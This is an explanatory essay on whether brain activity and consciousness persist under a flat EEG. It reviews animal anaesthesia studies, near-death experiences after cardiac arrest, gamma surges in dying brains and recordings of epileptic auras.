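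Using electrodes inside the skull, Lewis, Ching and colleagues (2013) found that during burst suppression one area of a patient's cortex could be in a burst while another was still suppressed. They reported this in *Local cortical dynamics of burst suppression in the anaesthetized brain*. Doctors had long thought that the whole cortex switched on and off together. *Isoflurane-Induced Burst Suppression Is a Thalamus-Modulated, Focal-Onset Rhythm With Persistent Local Asynchrony* reports that in rats, bursts start at different points in the neocortex and usually spread across it in less than a tenth of a second, too fast to see on an ordinary EEG trace. The paper also describes silencing the thalamus on one side with a nerve toxin, and concludes from the effect that the thalamus helps to start the bursts. In cats, some thalamic neurons keep firing between bursts.

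The neocortex may not be fully silent in the gaps between bursts either. In *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the skull of mice with a transparent sheet of 32 electrodes. The mice carried a gene that makes neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they fire, so the team could film some 18,000 neurons while recording the electrical signal from the surface of the cortex. Under 2% isoflurane, about 11,000 neurons were active mainly in the bursts and fired together early in each one. Another 7,000 or so were active mainly in the suppressions, when the electrical trace was nearly flat. These fired weakly and out of step with one another, and the team concluded that their signals had cancelled out.

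These electrodes lay directly on the brain, so neither distance nor bone can explain the flat trace. But the finding concerns gaps of seconds between bursts, and a long flat trace at a higher dose may be different. Calcium imaging is also slower and less direct than an electrical recording from inside a cell.

### One patient and 26 cats

Kroeger's study began with a man whom doctors in Romania had resuscitated after his heart and breathing stopped. He was unconscious and convulsing. They gave him the antiepileptic drugs carbamazepine and diazepam and the barbiturate anaesthetic thiopental, which reduced the convulsions to regular jerks. His EEG then showed a pattern the doctors did not recognise. Runs of small spikes, about six per second, appeared independently at several places on the scalp. Roughly every nine seconds, a larger, slower wave appeared at the same moment as a jerk.

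After six days the doctors stopped the drugs. The EEG went flat for a time and then changed to burst suppression. Withdrawing an anaesthetic should make a coma lighter, so the team reasoned that the man had been passing back up through the usual sequence, and that the strange pattern belonged to a coma deeper than the one that produces a flat line. The hypothesis rested on one patient with a damaged brain and three drugs in his blood, so they tested it in 26 healthy cats.

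The team anaesthetised the cats with ketamine and xylazine, paralysed them, and switched them to isoflurane at 1.3 to 1.5%. They then raised the dose to 4% while keeping temperature, breathing and heart rate within normal limits. They recorded field potentials, the summed voltage of nearby cells, with electrodes in the neocortex and hippocampus. They also inserted fine glass tubes into single neurons in both places to measure the voltage across each cell's membrane and see whether that cell was taking part in the recorded activity.

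Two distinct states appeared once the bursts had stopped.

| State | Isoflurane | EEG | Hippocampus | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst suppression | 2% | Bursts and flat gaps | Ripples in the gaps, about 16 per second | Active in the bursts |
| Flat line | 3% | Flat | Ripples continue, slower and larger | No ripples of its own |
| Nu-complexes | 4% | Flat, with a sharp wave less than once a second | Ripples at about 2 per second, and large discharges | Fires with each large discharge |

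### Ripples during the flat line

Kroeger and colleagues found a rhythm in the hippocampus that they called "ripples", a word most researchers use for a much faster oscillation. The rhythm appeared in the gaps of burst suppression and continued when the EEG became permanently flat. As the anaesthesia deepened, the rhythm slowed from about 16 waves per second to about two and grew roughly tenfold in amplitude, which suggests that more and more hippocampal cells were firing in step.

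At higher amplification, the team also saw faint waves in the neocortex that matched the ripples. Either neocortical cells were following the hippocampus, or the electrodes there were picking up hippocampal voltage by volume conduction. Recordings from inside cells showed that the waves came from the hippocampus. In the flat stretches between the large discharges, all 26 neocortical neurons kept a steady membrane voltage and showed no changes in time with the ripples, while hippocampal neurons fired about three times per ripple. Without the single-cell recordings, a researcher could easily have mistaken the faint waves for a neocortical rhythm.

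The cats had organised activity in the hippocampus while their EEG was flat. Kroeger and colleagues call the hippocampus subcortical, but it is allocortex, a type of cortex, so the finding does not show a subcortical structure working alone.

### Nu-complexes under deeper anaesthesia

When the dose rose above about 3.5%, activity returned to the EEG as sharp waves, each lasting around an eighth of a second. The team named them Nu-complexes because they look like the Greek letter ν. Unlike the ripples, they involved firing in the neocortex, where every neuron the team recorded produced a burst of impulses with each wave.

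The timing suggested that nu-complexes started in the hippocampus. Among the deep structures measured, they were largest there and peaked there first. The peaks came about 10 milliseconds later in the thalamus, 14 in the basal forebrain (a region at the base of the front of the brain) and 18 in the brainstem. Neocortical neurons fired about 43 milliseconds after hippocampal ones. Volume conduction is practically instantaneous, so these delays mean that the discharge travelled from cell to cell.

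Kroeger and colleagues also propose an explanation for why the hippocampus begins to drive the cortex at a dose that should suppress it further. Neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, can generate rhythms by themselves, but other regions normally keep them under control. Deep anaesthesia weakens that control, and the cells begin to oscillate and gradually synchronise. At first their signals stop at the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus whose cells are hard to excite. Once enough CA3 cells fire together, they activate the dentate gyrus, which excites the whole hippocampus at once, and the discharge spreads through the entorhinal cortex to the rest of the brain. The neurons are then briefly unable to fire and lose their common rhythm before the cycle starts again.

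Several measurements fit this account. Hippocampal cells began firing within about 12 milliseconds of one another in a Nu-complex, compared with 50 in a ripple. Six neurons, which the team judged from their position to be dentate cells, barely responded to ripples but fired with Nu-complexes. The first ripple after each Nu-complex was small, and later ones grew. But the team did not silence the hippocampus to see whether the Nu-complexes stopped, so the case for its leading role rests on timing and size. A structure the team did not record from could have fired earlier.

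The evidence that the patient's waves came from the hippocampus is weaker. Nobody placed electrodes inside his brain, so their origin is inferred from the cats. His large waves came about every nine seconds, much less often than the cats' did, and the small spikes between them were clearly visible on his scalp EEG, whereas the cats' ripples left the EEG flat. His large waves may also have been epileptic, since they coincided with jerks and he had recently been convulsing. Kroeger and colleagues note that Nu-complexes resemble the spikes that occur between epileptic seizures.

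Neurologists who were not involved in the research doubted that the state had much to do with coma. Scientific American's *Peculiar Brain Signals Found in “Flat-Lined” Patient* quotes Andrew Goldfine, then at Weill Cornell Medical College, who called it "coma plus anesthetics" and thought it unlikely to occur without drugs. Stephan Mayer of Columbia University found the work interesting but saw no great consequences for clinical practice. These objections concern what the state means for comatose patients and for diagnosing brain death. They do not undermine the recordings from the cats, which are enough to show that hippocampal activity can continue under a flat EEG.

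### Later recordings under anaesthesia

The ripples have some independent support. *A Comparison of Brain-State Dynamics across Common Anesthetic Agents* reports that in five rats on 2% isoflurane, the hippocampus produced low-voltage waves at 8 to 15 per second whenever the neocortex went flat between bursts, close to the rate Kroeger and colleagues measured in the same phase. There is less support for the Nu-complexes. Bogdan Florea, who co-wrote the original study, presents the same patient and the same cats in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Electroencephalography in patients with disturbed level of consciousness*, and adds no new case.

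In other experiments, the hippocampus was less active. *What happens in the brain when we die?* describes work by Charpier's group in which neurons in the hippocampus and thalamus of rodents were silent while the EEG was flat. The neurons still fired when the researchers injected current into them, and touching the animal's body still evoked a response in the neocortex. The group also evoked responses to sensory stimuli, including visual ones, in people with flat EEGs. The choice of drug may explain why the rodent results differ from those in Kroeger's cats, which received isoflurane. Charpier's review illustrates the drug-induced flat EEG with single-cell recordings from rats given pentobarbital, a barbiturate, and barbiturates and isoflurane may affect the hippocampus differently.

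The evidence on the neocortex conflicts in a similar way. Charpier holds that a flat EEG, whatever its cause, reflects a complete stop in the spontaneous activity of neurons, at least in the cerebral cortex. This is hard to reconcile with the 7,000 neurons that Xiao and colleagues found active during suppressions. The findings may differ because brief gaps under moderate anaesthesia are unlike a lasting flat line under a heavy dose. Sampling could also contribute. A fine glass tube records one cell at a time, and in the mice more than half of the neurons responded in fewer than five of the events, so a study of a few dozen cells could easily miss activity this sparse.

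What neurons can still do also depends on what flattened the EEG. Drugs flatten it 5 to 35 minutes after an injection, mainly by strengthening inhibition, and leave neurons able to respond. Loss of oxygen flattens a rat's EEG within about 40 seconds, as cells run short of the energy they need to signal. If the oxygen loss continues, the cells lose most of the voltage across their membranes. A hippocampal rhythm in a well-oxygenated cat is therefore weak evidence about activity in a human brain a minute after the heart stops.

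### Flat EEGs during deep cooling

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes cool the patient so that they can stop the circulation completely for a while. *Recommendations for Haemodynamic and Neurological Monitoring* reports that the EEG usually goes flat at around 15 to 18°C. Activity returns once blood flows again and the brain warms up, as it does after a flat EEG caused by anaesthesia.

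In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of experience in 36 such patients. While the circulation was stopped, a tablet showed pictures and headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana". The team obtained usable EEGs from only nine patients. Eight were flat in the five minutes before the circulation stopped. Three of these showed slow delta waves while it was stopped and were flat again afterwards. None of the 35 patients the team later interviewed remembered the pictures or the words. Three named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind, but these are among the most common fruits, and the researchers accept that this may have been chance. Three patients had memories they connected with the operation, including one of a conversation with God. None of those three had a usable EEG, and nobody could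 establish when the remembered events took place.

Ross and colleagues describe the delta waves as possible markers of consciousness. This interpretation is generous, because delta waves are also typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. The electrodes covered only the forehead and temples, and nobody recorded from inside the brain, so the study cannot show what deeper structures were doing.

### From hidden activity to experience

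Kroeger's cats showed no sign of experience in either state, but they were paralysed and could not have shown one. The dose is better evidence that they were unconscious. They were already anaesthetised at 1.3 to 1.5% isoflurane before the team more than doubled the concentration. Florin Amzica, who led the research, told Scientific American that "during a flat line, consciousness is abolished", and that it would make no sense for it to return in a still deeper coma. He inferred this from the depth of the coma and had not measured consciousness. Subcorticalists have little reason to disagree with him. Isoflurane acts on the brainstem as well as the cortex, so their view doesn't predict experience in these cats either.

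The pattern of this activity also suggests that it does not support consciousness. In a Nu-complex, neurons across the brain fire in a single volley and then fall silent. This resembles the intense, uniform firing of a generalised seizure, which is incompatible with consciousness according to integrated information theory. In mice, Xiao and colleagues could predict the activity of individual neurons from the surface signal much better under anaesthesia than during wakefulness, and they infer that the anaesthetised cortex had settled into simpler, more repetitive patterns. Evidently, large numbers of neurons can be active, in the neocortex as well as the hippocampus, while an animal is unconscious by every ordinary standard.

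A flat scalp EEG does not rule out brain activity, and brain activity alone does not establish consciousness. If a patient reports an experience from a period when the EEG was flat, hidden activity could have produced it, but that is not evidence that the experience happened during that period rather than before or after it. Even if the timing were certain, the report would not show that the brainstem alone had produced the experience, because the hippocampus or scattered neurons in the neocortex might have been active throughout.

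## Experiences reported after cardiac arrest

People who survive a cardiac arrest sometimes describe vivid experiences from around the time their hearts stopped. They may recall watching from near the ceiling as doctors worked on their bodies, passing through a tunnel, or meeting dead relatives in a bright light. Researchers call these near-death experiences, and many people who have had one say it seemed more real than waking life. The cardiologist Pim van Lommel and the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson argue that these experiences happen while the EEG is flat, when the brain cannot be producing them.

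Their argument is as much a problem for subcorticalists as for corticalists. A cardiac arrest stops blood flow to the whole brain, and the brainstem fails along with the cortex. The pupils stop responding to light, the gag reflex disappears and breathing stops. Testing the subcorticalist view would require a brainstem that still works while the cortex is inactive, and an arrest does not produce that condition.

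### From a stopped heart to a flat EEG

*Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain* (Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It starts from EEG recordings made when doctors briefly stopped patients' hearts, for example to test a defibrillator. The alpha and beta waves typical of wakefulness disappeared after an average of 6.5 seconds. Slow delta waves replaced them and then faded, and the EEG was flat 10 to 30 seconds after the heart stopped. When circulation returned within about 45 seconds, the EEG recovered in roughly a minute.

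Unplanned arrests last longer than that. Van Lommel and Greyson (2023), in *Critique of Recent Report of Electrical Activity in the Dying Human Brain*, estimate that they last at least one to two minutes in a coronary care unit and longer elsewhere. They conclude that all 562 survivors in four studies "must have had" a flat EEG. Between 10% and 20% of them reported a near-death experience, and a few described events that staff later confirmed. Angeli-Faez and colleagues infer that consciousness can exist apart from the brain, which may normally act as a kind of filter or transmitter.

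The early part of this argument is well supported, but the claim about the 562 survivors is inferred from other patients, because emergency teams do not stop to attach EEG electrodes. The inference is reasonable for the first minute of an untreated arrest and less secure once someone starts chest compressions, which in dogs supply the brain with 5 to 10% of its normal blood flow. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what patients remember after an arrest, notes that areas of no flow, low flow and increased flow may coexist in the brain for a while, which could allow brief local activity. Angeli-Faez and colleagues accept that the EEG during a long resuscitation may be irregular rather than flat.

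### The prospective studies

The best evidence on how often these experiences occur comes from prospective studies, in which researchers approach every suitable survivor at a hospital, not just those who come forward with a story. In *Near-death experience in survivors of cardiac arrest* (2001), van Lommel, van Wees and colleagues studied 344 consecutive patients at ten Dutch hospitals. Sixty-two (18%) reported a near-death experience, or 12% counting only the deeper experiences. In *Incidence and correlates of near-death experiences in a cardiac care unit* (2003), Greyson studied 1,595 heart patients. Ten percent of the 116 who had had an arrest reported such experiences, compared with 1% of those with other serious heart conditions.

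The resuscitation researcher Sam Parnia has led two larger projects. *AWARE* (2014) covered 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 140 survivors who gave a first interview, 46% had memories, many with themes that are not typical of near-death experiences, such as fear or animals and plants. Nine of the 101 who completed a longer interview had near-death experiences, and two of them recalled seeing and hearing their resuscitation.

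The follow-up, AWARE II, added brain recordings (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi et al., 2023, *AWAreness during REsuscitation*). Teams at 25 sites attached EEG electrodes and an oxygen sensor to patients during resuscitation. A tablet displayed an image and headphones played sounds, to test whether patients could later identify either. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 were well enough to interview. Eleven had memories suggesting consciousness during the arrest, and six of these described what Parnia calls a "recalled experience of death". Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sounds.

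| Study | Survivors interviewed | Near-death experiences | EEG during the arrest from anyone who reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Lommel and colleagues, 2001 | 344 | 62 | None |
| Greyson, 2003 | 116 | About 10% | None |
| AWARE, 2014 | 101 in full | 9 | None |
| Parnia and colleagues, 2023 | 28 | 6 | None |

Parnia's team obtained interpretable EEGs from 53 patients, but only two of them were among the 28 survivors interviewed, and neither had any explicit memory of the arrest. No prospective study has recorded a person's EEG during a cardiac arrest from which they later reported an experience. The small study of deep cooling by Ross and colleagues also lacked such a recording.

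The AWARE II recordings also complicate the claim that the EEG stays flat. Almost half of the patients with interpretable recordings had suppressed or absent activity, but about half had some delta, theta, alpha or beta waves, in some cases 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though the oxygen sensor readings averaged 43%, below the normal range of 60 to 80%. Parnia and colleagues suggest that the waves may be a marker of consciousness. In a letter published by Newswise, Greyson objected that no patient had both the waves and a memory, and that chest compressions and muscle activity could have contaminated the signal.

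Greyson's objection is sound, but it also weakens his own argument. If the waves came from the brain, many patients do not have a flat EEG throughout resuscitation, and nobody can assume that the 562 earlier survivors had one. If the waves were artefacts, the one large study to record EEGs during resuscitation provides little evidence about the brain in that state.

### When the experience takes place

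Even a perfect EEG recording would not show when a near-death experience happened, because people describe it hours or days later and their memory does not indicate the time. The experience could have happened in the last seconds before the person lost consciousness or while the brain was recovering, or the brain might have assembled the memory afterwards. Anil Seth favours this last explanation for most cases. He told Nautilus, in *The Afterlife Is in Our Heads* (2022), that a brain with a flat EEG most likely could not form a memory.

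Angeli-Faez and colleagues give several reasons to think the experiences happen during the arrest. Survivors remember the near-death experience in detail but rarely remember collapsing, so the experience probably did not begin while they were awake. In Greyson's study, patients who had a near-death experience were more likely than others to say that they had lost consciousness. In van Lommel's study, the experiences were about as common after long periods of unconsciousness as after short ones.

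These points count against the experiences happening in the last waking seconds, but they do little to exclude the recovery period. A patient can lie unresponsive for a long time after the heart restarts while the brain partly works. According to Angeli-Faez and colleagues' own review, the EEG can take hours or days to return to normal after a long arrest. Someone who had a vivid dream-like experience during those hours would probably also say that they had lost consciousness. Since every survivor goes through a recovery, the lack of a link between the experiences and the length of unconsciousness does not favour the arrest over the recovery period.

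Fainting experiments show that a brain briefly short of blood can produce similar experiences. In a study described in Nautilus, researchers made 42 volunteers faint by lowering their blood pressure. Of these, 47% felt that they had entered another world, 20% met strange beings, 17% saw a light and 16% had an out-of-body experience. In a more recent fainting study cited by Angeli-Faez and colleagues, the EEG during such experiences contained both slow waves and faster beta waves, so the brain was still active. People also have near-death experiences without losing blood flow, for instance while falling from a mountain, and Greyson accepts that these are no different from those of people whose hearts have stopped. The content of an experience therefore cannot show that it happened during an arrest.

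### Perceptions that could fix the time

An accurate description of something that happened only during the arrest would help to date a patient's experience. In 2009 the near-death researcher Janice Holden reviewed 107 cases in which people reported perceiving their surroundings while unresponsive. She found at least weak evidence that the description was completely accurate in 92% of the cases, and independent sources such as nurses or medical records had corroborated 34%. But people are more likely to record and publish an accurate story than a mistaken one, so the 92% is a poor guide to how reliable such perceptions are.

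In a well-known case from van Lommel's study, a man who arrived at the hospital in a coma later described the room where staff had resuscitated him. He also knew that a nurse had taken out his dentures and where she had put them, and the nurse confirmed his account. According to Angeli-Faez and colleagues, she removed the dentures during a brief pause in chest compressions, while staff inserted a breathing tube. In the best case from AWARE, a man described staff he had not seen before and events during his resuscitation, and medical records showed that the team had used an automated defibrillator. Parnia's team estimated from how the machine works that the events he described had lasted two to three minutes.

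Neither man had an EEG. Angeli-Faez and colleagues think the second man's cortex was probably silent or severely impaired, because he was deeply unresponsive. But patients who follow commands only in their heads show that a person can be unresponsive and aware. Staff had also started chest compressions as soon as his heart stopped. In AWARE II, Parnia and colleagues classed two of the 28 survivors as having come out of a coma during resuscitation, so compressions can apparently sustain enough brain function for some awareness. A patient in that state might hear voices and feel hands, and later turn these sensations into a picture of the room. Neither man necessarily did this, but because it is possible, an accurate perception during resuscitation does not show that the brain was inactive at the time.

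### The Pam Reynolds case

The case of the American patient Pam Reynolds avoids several of these problems, because surgeons deliberately stopped her circulation while monitoring her brain. She had a giant aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, at the base of her brain. To remove it safely, the team anaesthetised her, cooled her body to about 15.6°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head. An EEG recorded activity in her cortex, and small speakers in her ears played clicks, which normally evoke a measurable response in the brainstem. During the arrest, the EEG was flat and the clicks evoked no response.

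Reynolds later described leaving her body and observing the operation. She then felt herself pulled through a tunnel towards a light, where she met dead relatives who told her to go back. The cardiologist Michael Sabom published her account in 1998. The table lists what she described alongside the stages of the operation.

| Stage | State of the brain | What she described | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
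| Anaesthesia, while a surgeon exposed blood vessels at the top of her leg | Anaesthetised, with blood circulating | A woman remarking that her veins and arteries were very small | The surgical record names a female surgeon and an unexpectedly small artery |
| Cooling | Falling temperature | Nothing that anyone has matched to this stage | None |
| Circulatory arrest | Flat EEG, no brainstem response to clicks | Possibly the tunnel, light and relatives | None possible, as they match no event in the room |
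| After circulation returned | Anaesthetised and recovering | The song "Hotel California" playing as she returned to her body | A neurosurgeon confirmed that the song had been playing |

The perceptions that anyone can check therefore come from before and after the arrest, and Angeli-Faez and colleagues agree. But they infer that Reynolds was aware throughout the arrest, because she remembered one unbroken sequence that began before it and ended after it.

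The patient's memory cannot establish when her experiences occurred. A person who loses consciousness does not experience the gap, so a memory from before it can seem continuous with one from after it. She might have experienced the tunnel and the relatives during anaesthesia, during recovery, or both. She could have given the same account if she had been briefly aware at the start and end of the operation and unconscious in between.

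Holden found it odd that Reynolds never mentioned the clicks, since someone hearing through her ears should have noticed them. Her omission is a fair reason to ask how she heard the conversation, though she might have heard the clicks and forgotten them, or thought them not worth mentioning. The omission does not help date the experience, because the conversation took place while blood was still reaching her brain.

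### Surges of activity in dying brains

Other researchers have looked for brain activity near death that could explain the experiences. In the best-known study, *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain*, Borjigin, Lee and colleagues (2013) recorded from electrodes implanted in nine rats as the animals' hearts stopped. Most brain waves weakened, but within the first 30 seconds, before the EEG went flat, the rats had a burst of gamma activity, the fast waves above about 25 per second that many researchers associate with perception.

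Yong (2013) reports in *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness* that the gamma waves were also twice as synchronised across the brain as when the rats were awake or anaesthetised. Connections between the front and back of the brain, as measured from the recordings, were five to eight times stronger. Jimo Borjigin regards the burst as a sign of heightened consciousness and suggests that a brain in danger may become hyper-alert.

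In *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2013) replied that the surge was a small remnant of the brain's normal activity. At its peak, gamma made up more than half of the electrical power, compared with under 5% in waking rats, mainly because power at other frequencies had collapsed. Borjigin's team answered that the synchrony of the gamma waves mattered more than the total power. But gamma activity can also increase in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol, so it is an unreliable sign of consciousness. The rats had also received an anaesthetic before their hearts stopped, which makes a burst of heightened awareness even less likely.

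All nine rats had the surge, yet most human survivors report no experience. Borjigin's team suggested that people vary more than laboratory rats do, and that many may have an experience but forget it. Parnia offered a simpler explanation: calcium rushes into brain cells when blood stops reaching them, and this could itself produce electrical activity.

In people, researchers have found surges of brain activity in some dying patients but not others. In 2009 Chawla and colleagues saw brief spikes on the brain monitors of seven patients as their blood pressure disappeared. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues, 2022) describes a full EEG recorded as an 87-year-old man with a head injury died. His gamma activity rose shortly before cardiac arrest and fell afterward, though it then made up a larger share of his remaining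 brain activity.

The most detailed human study is *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023), by Xu, Mihaylova, Borjigin and colleagues. They examined the EEGs of four comatose patients whose doctors had withdrawn mechanical ventilation. Within seconds of the withdrawal, gamma power rose in two of them, by a factor of between 2 and 391 depending on the patient and the site. Synchrony increased within the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, which is part of integrated information theory's "hot zone", and between that area and the frontal lobes.

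For the most part, these patients were short of oxygen but not yet in cardiac arrest. Van Lommel and Greyson point out that the surge occurred only in the two whose heart rates first went up. In one of them, however, Xu and colleagues also report strong coupling between gamma and slower waves during a 33-second pause in the heartbeat. This is some evidence of organised brain activity after the heart stops, though only over a period much shorter than most resuscitations.

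Neither the rats nor the patients could report anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot link the surge to an experience and that it may be a pathological effect of dying. Both patients with surges had a history of seizures. The team found no seizures on the EEG in the last hours of life but could not rule out small ones deep in the brain.

### Muscle or brain?

Muscles in the forehead, temples and jaw produce electrical signals in the same frequency range as gamma waves. In 2007 Whitham and colleagues recorded scalp EEGs from two men before and after paralysing their muscles with a drug. Paralysis reduced gamma-range power by a factor of 10 to 200, which means that much of the apparent gamma activity on a normal scalp recording comes from muscle.

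Greyson, van Lommel and Fenwick (2022), in *Recent Report of Electroencephalogram of a Dying Human Brain*, suggest that the gamma activity recorded in Vicente's patient may have come from muscle. It was strongest between 40 and 120 waves per second, a range typical of muscle, and appeared mainly at the frontal and temporal electrodes, which lie over muscle. They also note that his heart was still producing electrical activity after the point Vicente's team identified as cardiac arrest.

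Muscle activity is a less likely explanation for the surges in Xu's patients. The team used a statistical method to separate muscle signals from brain signals and found no muscle component in one patient during the first surge, although movement while staff removed the breathing tube had inflated some of the readings. In the other patient, they found two muscle components, both near the temples. Removing these only made the surge smaller, and the increased synchrony at the back of the head did not change. Muscle activity is even less likely to explain the surges in rats, because their electrodes were inside the skull.

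### A surge from the amygdala?

Even if the surge is real brain activity, it may not come from the cortex beneath the electrodes. Shaw (2024), in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, proposes that it starts in the amygdala and reaches the surface by volume conduction. On this account, all the electrodes picked up the same distant signal, and Borjigin's team mistook it for synchronised activity in the cortex.

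Shaw bases the proposal on a 1984 experiment in which Gurvitch and colleagues anaesthetised dogs with ether, stopped their hearts and resuscitated them. About 30 minutes after resuscitation began, while the cortex was nearly silent, large bursts of activity appeared in the amygdala, and much smaller waves appeared across the cortex at the same moments. When the researchers destroyed the amygdala or injected it with a local anaesthetic, the cortical waves shrank or disappeared.

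This is good evidence that the amygdala drove the waves in the dogs, but it does not show how they reached the cortex. Gurvitch's team thought that nerve signals carried them through the thalamus. Shaw prefers passive spread because the cortical waves were so small, but weak nerve signals reaching an impaired cortex could also produce small waves. Passive spread would be difficult if the amygdala has a closed field. The two explanations cannot be distinguished without recordings that measure the delay between the amygdala and the cortex.

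The inference from dogs to rats is more doubtful. The dogs' bursts had about 8 to 13 waves per second, and the rats' had around 40. Shaw attributes the difference to species, resuscitation and ether, which slows the amygdala's rhythms. This is possible, since the amygdala normally produces bursts at around 40 waves per second. But the dogs' bursts came half an hour into resuscitation, while the rats' came seconds after the heart stopped.

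Borjigin's team also measured a strong increase in directed connectivity, meaning that activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. A single signal that reaches every electrode at once should not create this effect, although noise can distort the measure. In Xu's patients, the earliest changes were over the somatosensory cortex, towards the top of the head, and not over the temporal lobes, where the amygdala lies. The proposal is therefore possible for the rats but less convincing for the patients.

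Shaw suggests testing the proposal directly by destroying the amygdala in rats before stopping their hearts. If the surge still occurred, the proposal would be wrong. If it disappeared, that would support an amygdala origin but not settle how the signal spreads. Either way, Shaw does not think amygdala discharges could produce a near-death experience. Drugs such as DMT and ketamine can cause similar experiences, and he notes that they mainly produce slow waves, though he accepts that some studies have also found increased gamma activity.

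### Whether hidden activity could explain the experiences

One reply to van Lommel and Greyson is that the experiences come from activity deep in the brain, which can continue while a scalp EEG is flat. This reply works only if such activity occurs during an arrest and is enough to produce a rich experience that the patient later remembers.

There is little evidence that organised brain activity continues during cardiac arrest. Kroeger's cats showed hippocampal rhythms and Nu-complexes under deep anaesthesia, but their oxygen supply was normal. Recordings from inside the cortex of dying patients suggest that organised activity stops. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* describes a sharp fall in activity throughout the brain after the heart stops, which lasts two to three minutes. A wave of spreading depolarisation follows, in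 which neurons lose the voltage across their membranes. According to *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, the wave starts between 13 and 266 seconds after the cortex falls silent. The wave is electrical activity, but it reflects failing cells rather than organised processing. Small islands of working tissue might survive while compressions supply some blood, but nobody has recorded one in a person who later described an experience.

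The evidence that such activity would be enough to produce near-death experiences is weaker still. As Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath put it, what matters is whether the brain has the type of activity that researchers think conscious experience needs, not whether it has any activity at all. These experiences involve detailed scenes, familiar faces, speech, memories and a sense of self. The main corticalist theories tie such experiences to processes in the neocortex, and none holds that the hippocampus or amygdala could produce a visual scene on its own. A corticalist who used this reply would have to give up the claim that rich experience depends on the neocortex.

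Subcorticalists cannot easily use the reply either. On Merker's view, a brainstem that survived the arrest might support a bare feeling of distress or calm, but it is unlikely to support the experience of talking with a dead relative.

Corticalists could argue that patches of neocortex too small to register at the scalp might still be active. But these patches would have to work together with almost no blood supply, and the hippocampus would have to work well enough to store a memory. The dating problem gives corticalists a better reply. If the experience happened before the EEG went flat or after activity returned, an ordinary, if disturbed, cortex could have produced it. Nobody has shown that near-death experiences occur at these times, but this timing fits the evidence from fainting, and no recorded case rules it out.

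### What would settle it

George Mashour, who co-wrote the rat study, told Yong that researchers need electrode recordings from someone who has a near-death experience and survives to describe it. Michigan Medicine, in *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain*, also calls for larger studies of intensive-care patients who survive an arrest during EEG monitoring. Such recordings would show brain activity during the arrest, but they would not establish when the experience occurred.

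To show when the experience occurred, a patient would have to report something that could only have been perceived while the recording was flat. A computer could choose a random word or image, show it only during that period, and keep it secret from the staff. An interviewer who did not know the answer would then question the patient before anyone else discussed the operation. Correct answers would need to exceed chance across many patients, since a single one could be luck.

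Planned operations with deep cooling are the most practical setting for such a study, because the team knows in advance when the circulation will stop. Ross and colleagues tried a simple version but lost most of their EEGs. The most common reason, in 17 of 27 failures, was that nobody transferred the file, which better training could correct. A full set of scalp electrodes would give better coverage, and clicks like those used in the Reynolds operation would test the brainstem. Only electrodes inside the brain could show what the hippocampus and amygdala were doing. Surgeons could not justify inserting these for research alone, so the study would need a rare patient who already had them for medical reasons.

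If patients could identify targets shown while every recorded structure was silent, van Lommel and Greyson would have strong evidence for their claim. If the hippocampus or amygdala was active at the time but the neocortex was not, correct identifications would instead challenge the view that rich experience needs the neocortex. Repeated failure to identify the targets would be harder to interpret, because a patient might have an experience without noticing the target, or might forget it. But if patients kept reporting vivid experiences and could identify only targets shown while the cortex was active, there would be a much stronger case that the experiences happened during those periods.

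## Seizures in the hippocampus, amygdala and other deep structures

During epileptic seizures, researchers can time a patient's experience against brain activity, which they have not been able to do with recordings during cardiac arrest. In a seizure, a large group of neurons fires abnormally intensely and in sync, often starting in one small area. Some patients notice the start and can report it as it happens. If electrodes lie near that area, researchers can match the report, to within a few seconds, with a discharge in a known place.

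The aura is the part of the seizure that the patient notices. In epilepsy of the hippocampus, common auras include discomfort in the stomach, fear, déjà vu and a sense of detachment from oneself, according to *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*. Some patients suddenly recall a fragment of their past with a vivid sense of being there.

An aura is itself a small seizure, which neurologists call a focal aware seizure (a simple partial seizure in older papers). It may end there or develop into a focal impaired awareness seizure, in which the patient stops responding and later remembers little or nothing. In a subclinical seizure, electrodes record a discharge but the patient reports nothing and observers see nothing unusual.

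### Locating a discharge and timing it against an aura

A depth electrode is a thin probe with a row of contacts a few millimetres apart. Surgeons insert several into the hippocampus, the amygdala and any other area they suspect of starting the seizures. The patient then stays in hospital and is filmed until enough seizures have occurred. The video and electrical recordings are synchronised. When an aura comes, the patient presses a button or tells a nurse, who asks questions to check whether the patient can still respond.

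Neurologists look for the electrode contact where an abnormal rhythm first appeared. If the voltage changes steeply from one contact to the next, the source is close by. Subtracting one contact's signal from its neighbour's removes most of what has spread passively from further away. A delay between two places suggests that nerve fibres carried the rhythm from one to the other.

Lam, Cole and Cash (2019), in *New Approaches to Studying Silent Mesial Temporal Lobe Seizures in Alzheimer's Disease*, describe a less invasive method that leaves the skull intact. A surgeon passes a fine electrode through the cheek and the foramen ovale, a natural opening in the base of the skull. The electrode sits in the fluid beside the medial temporal lobe, where it records the hippocampus and nearby structures well but nothing else.

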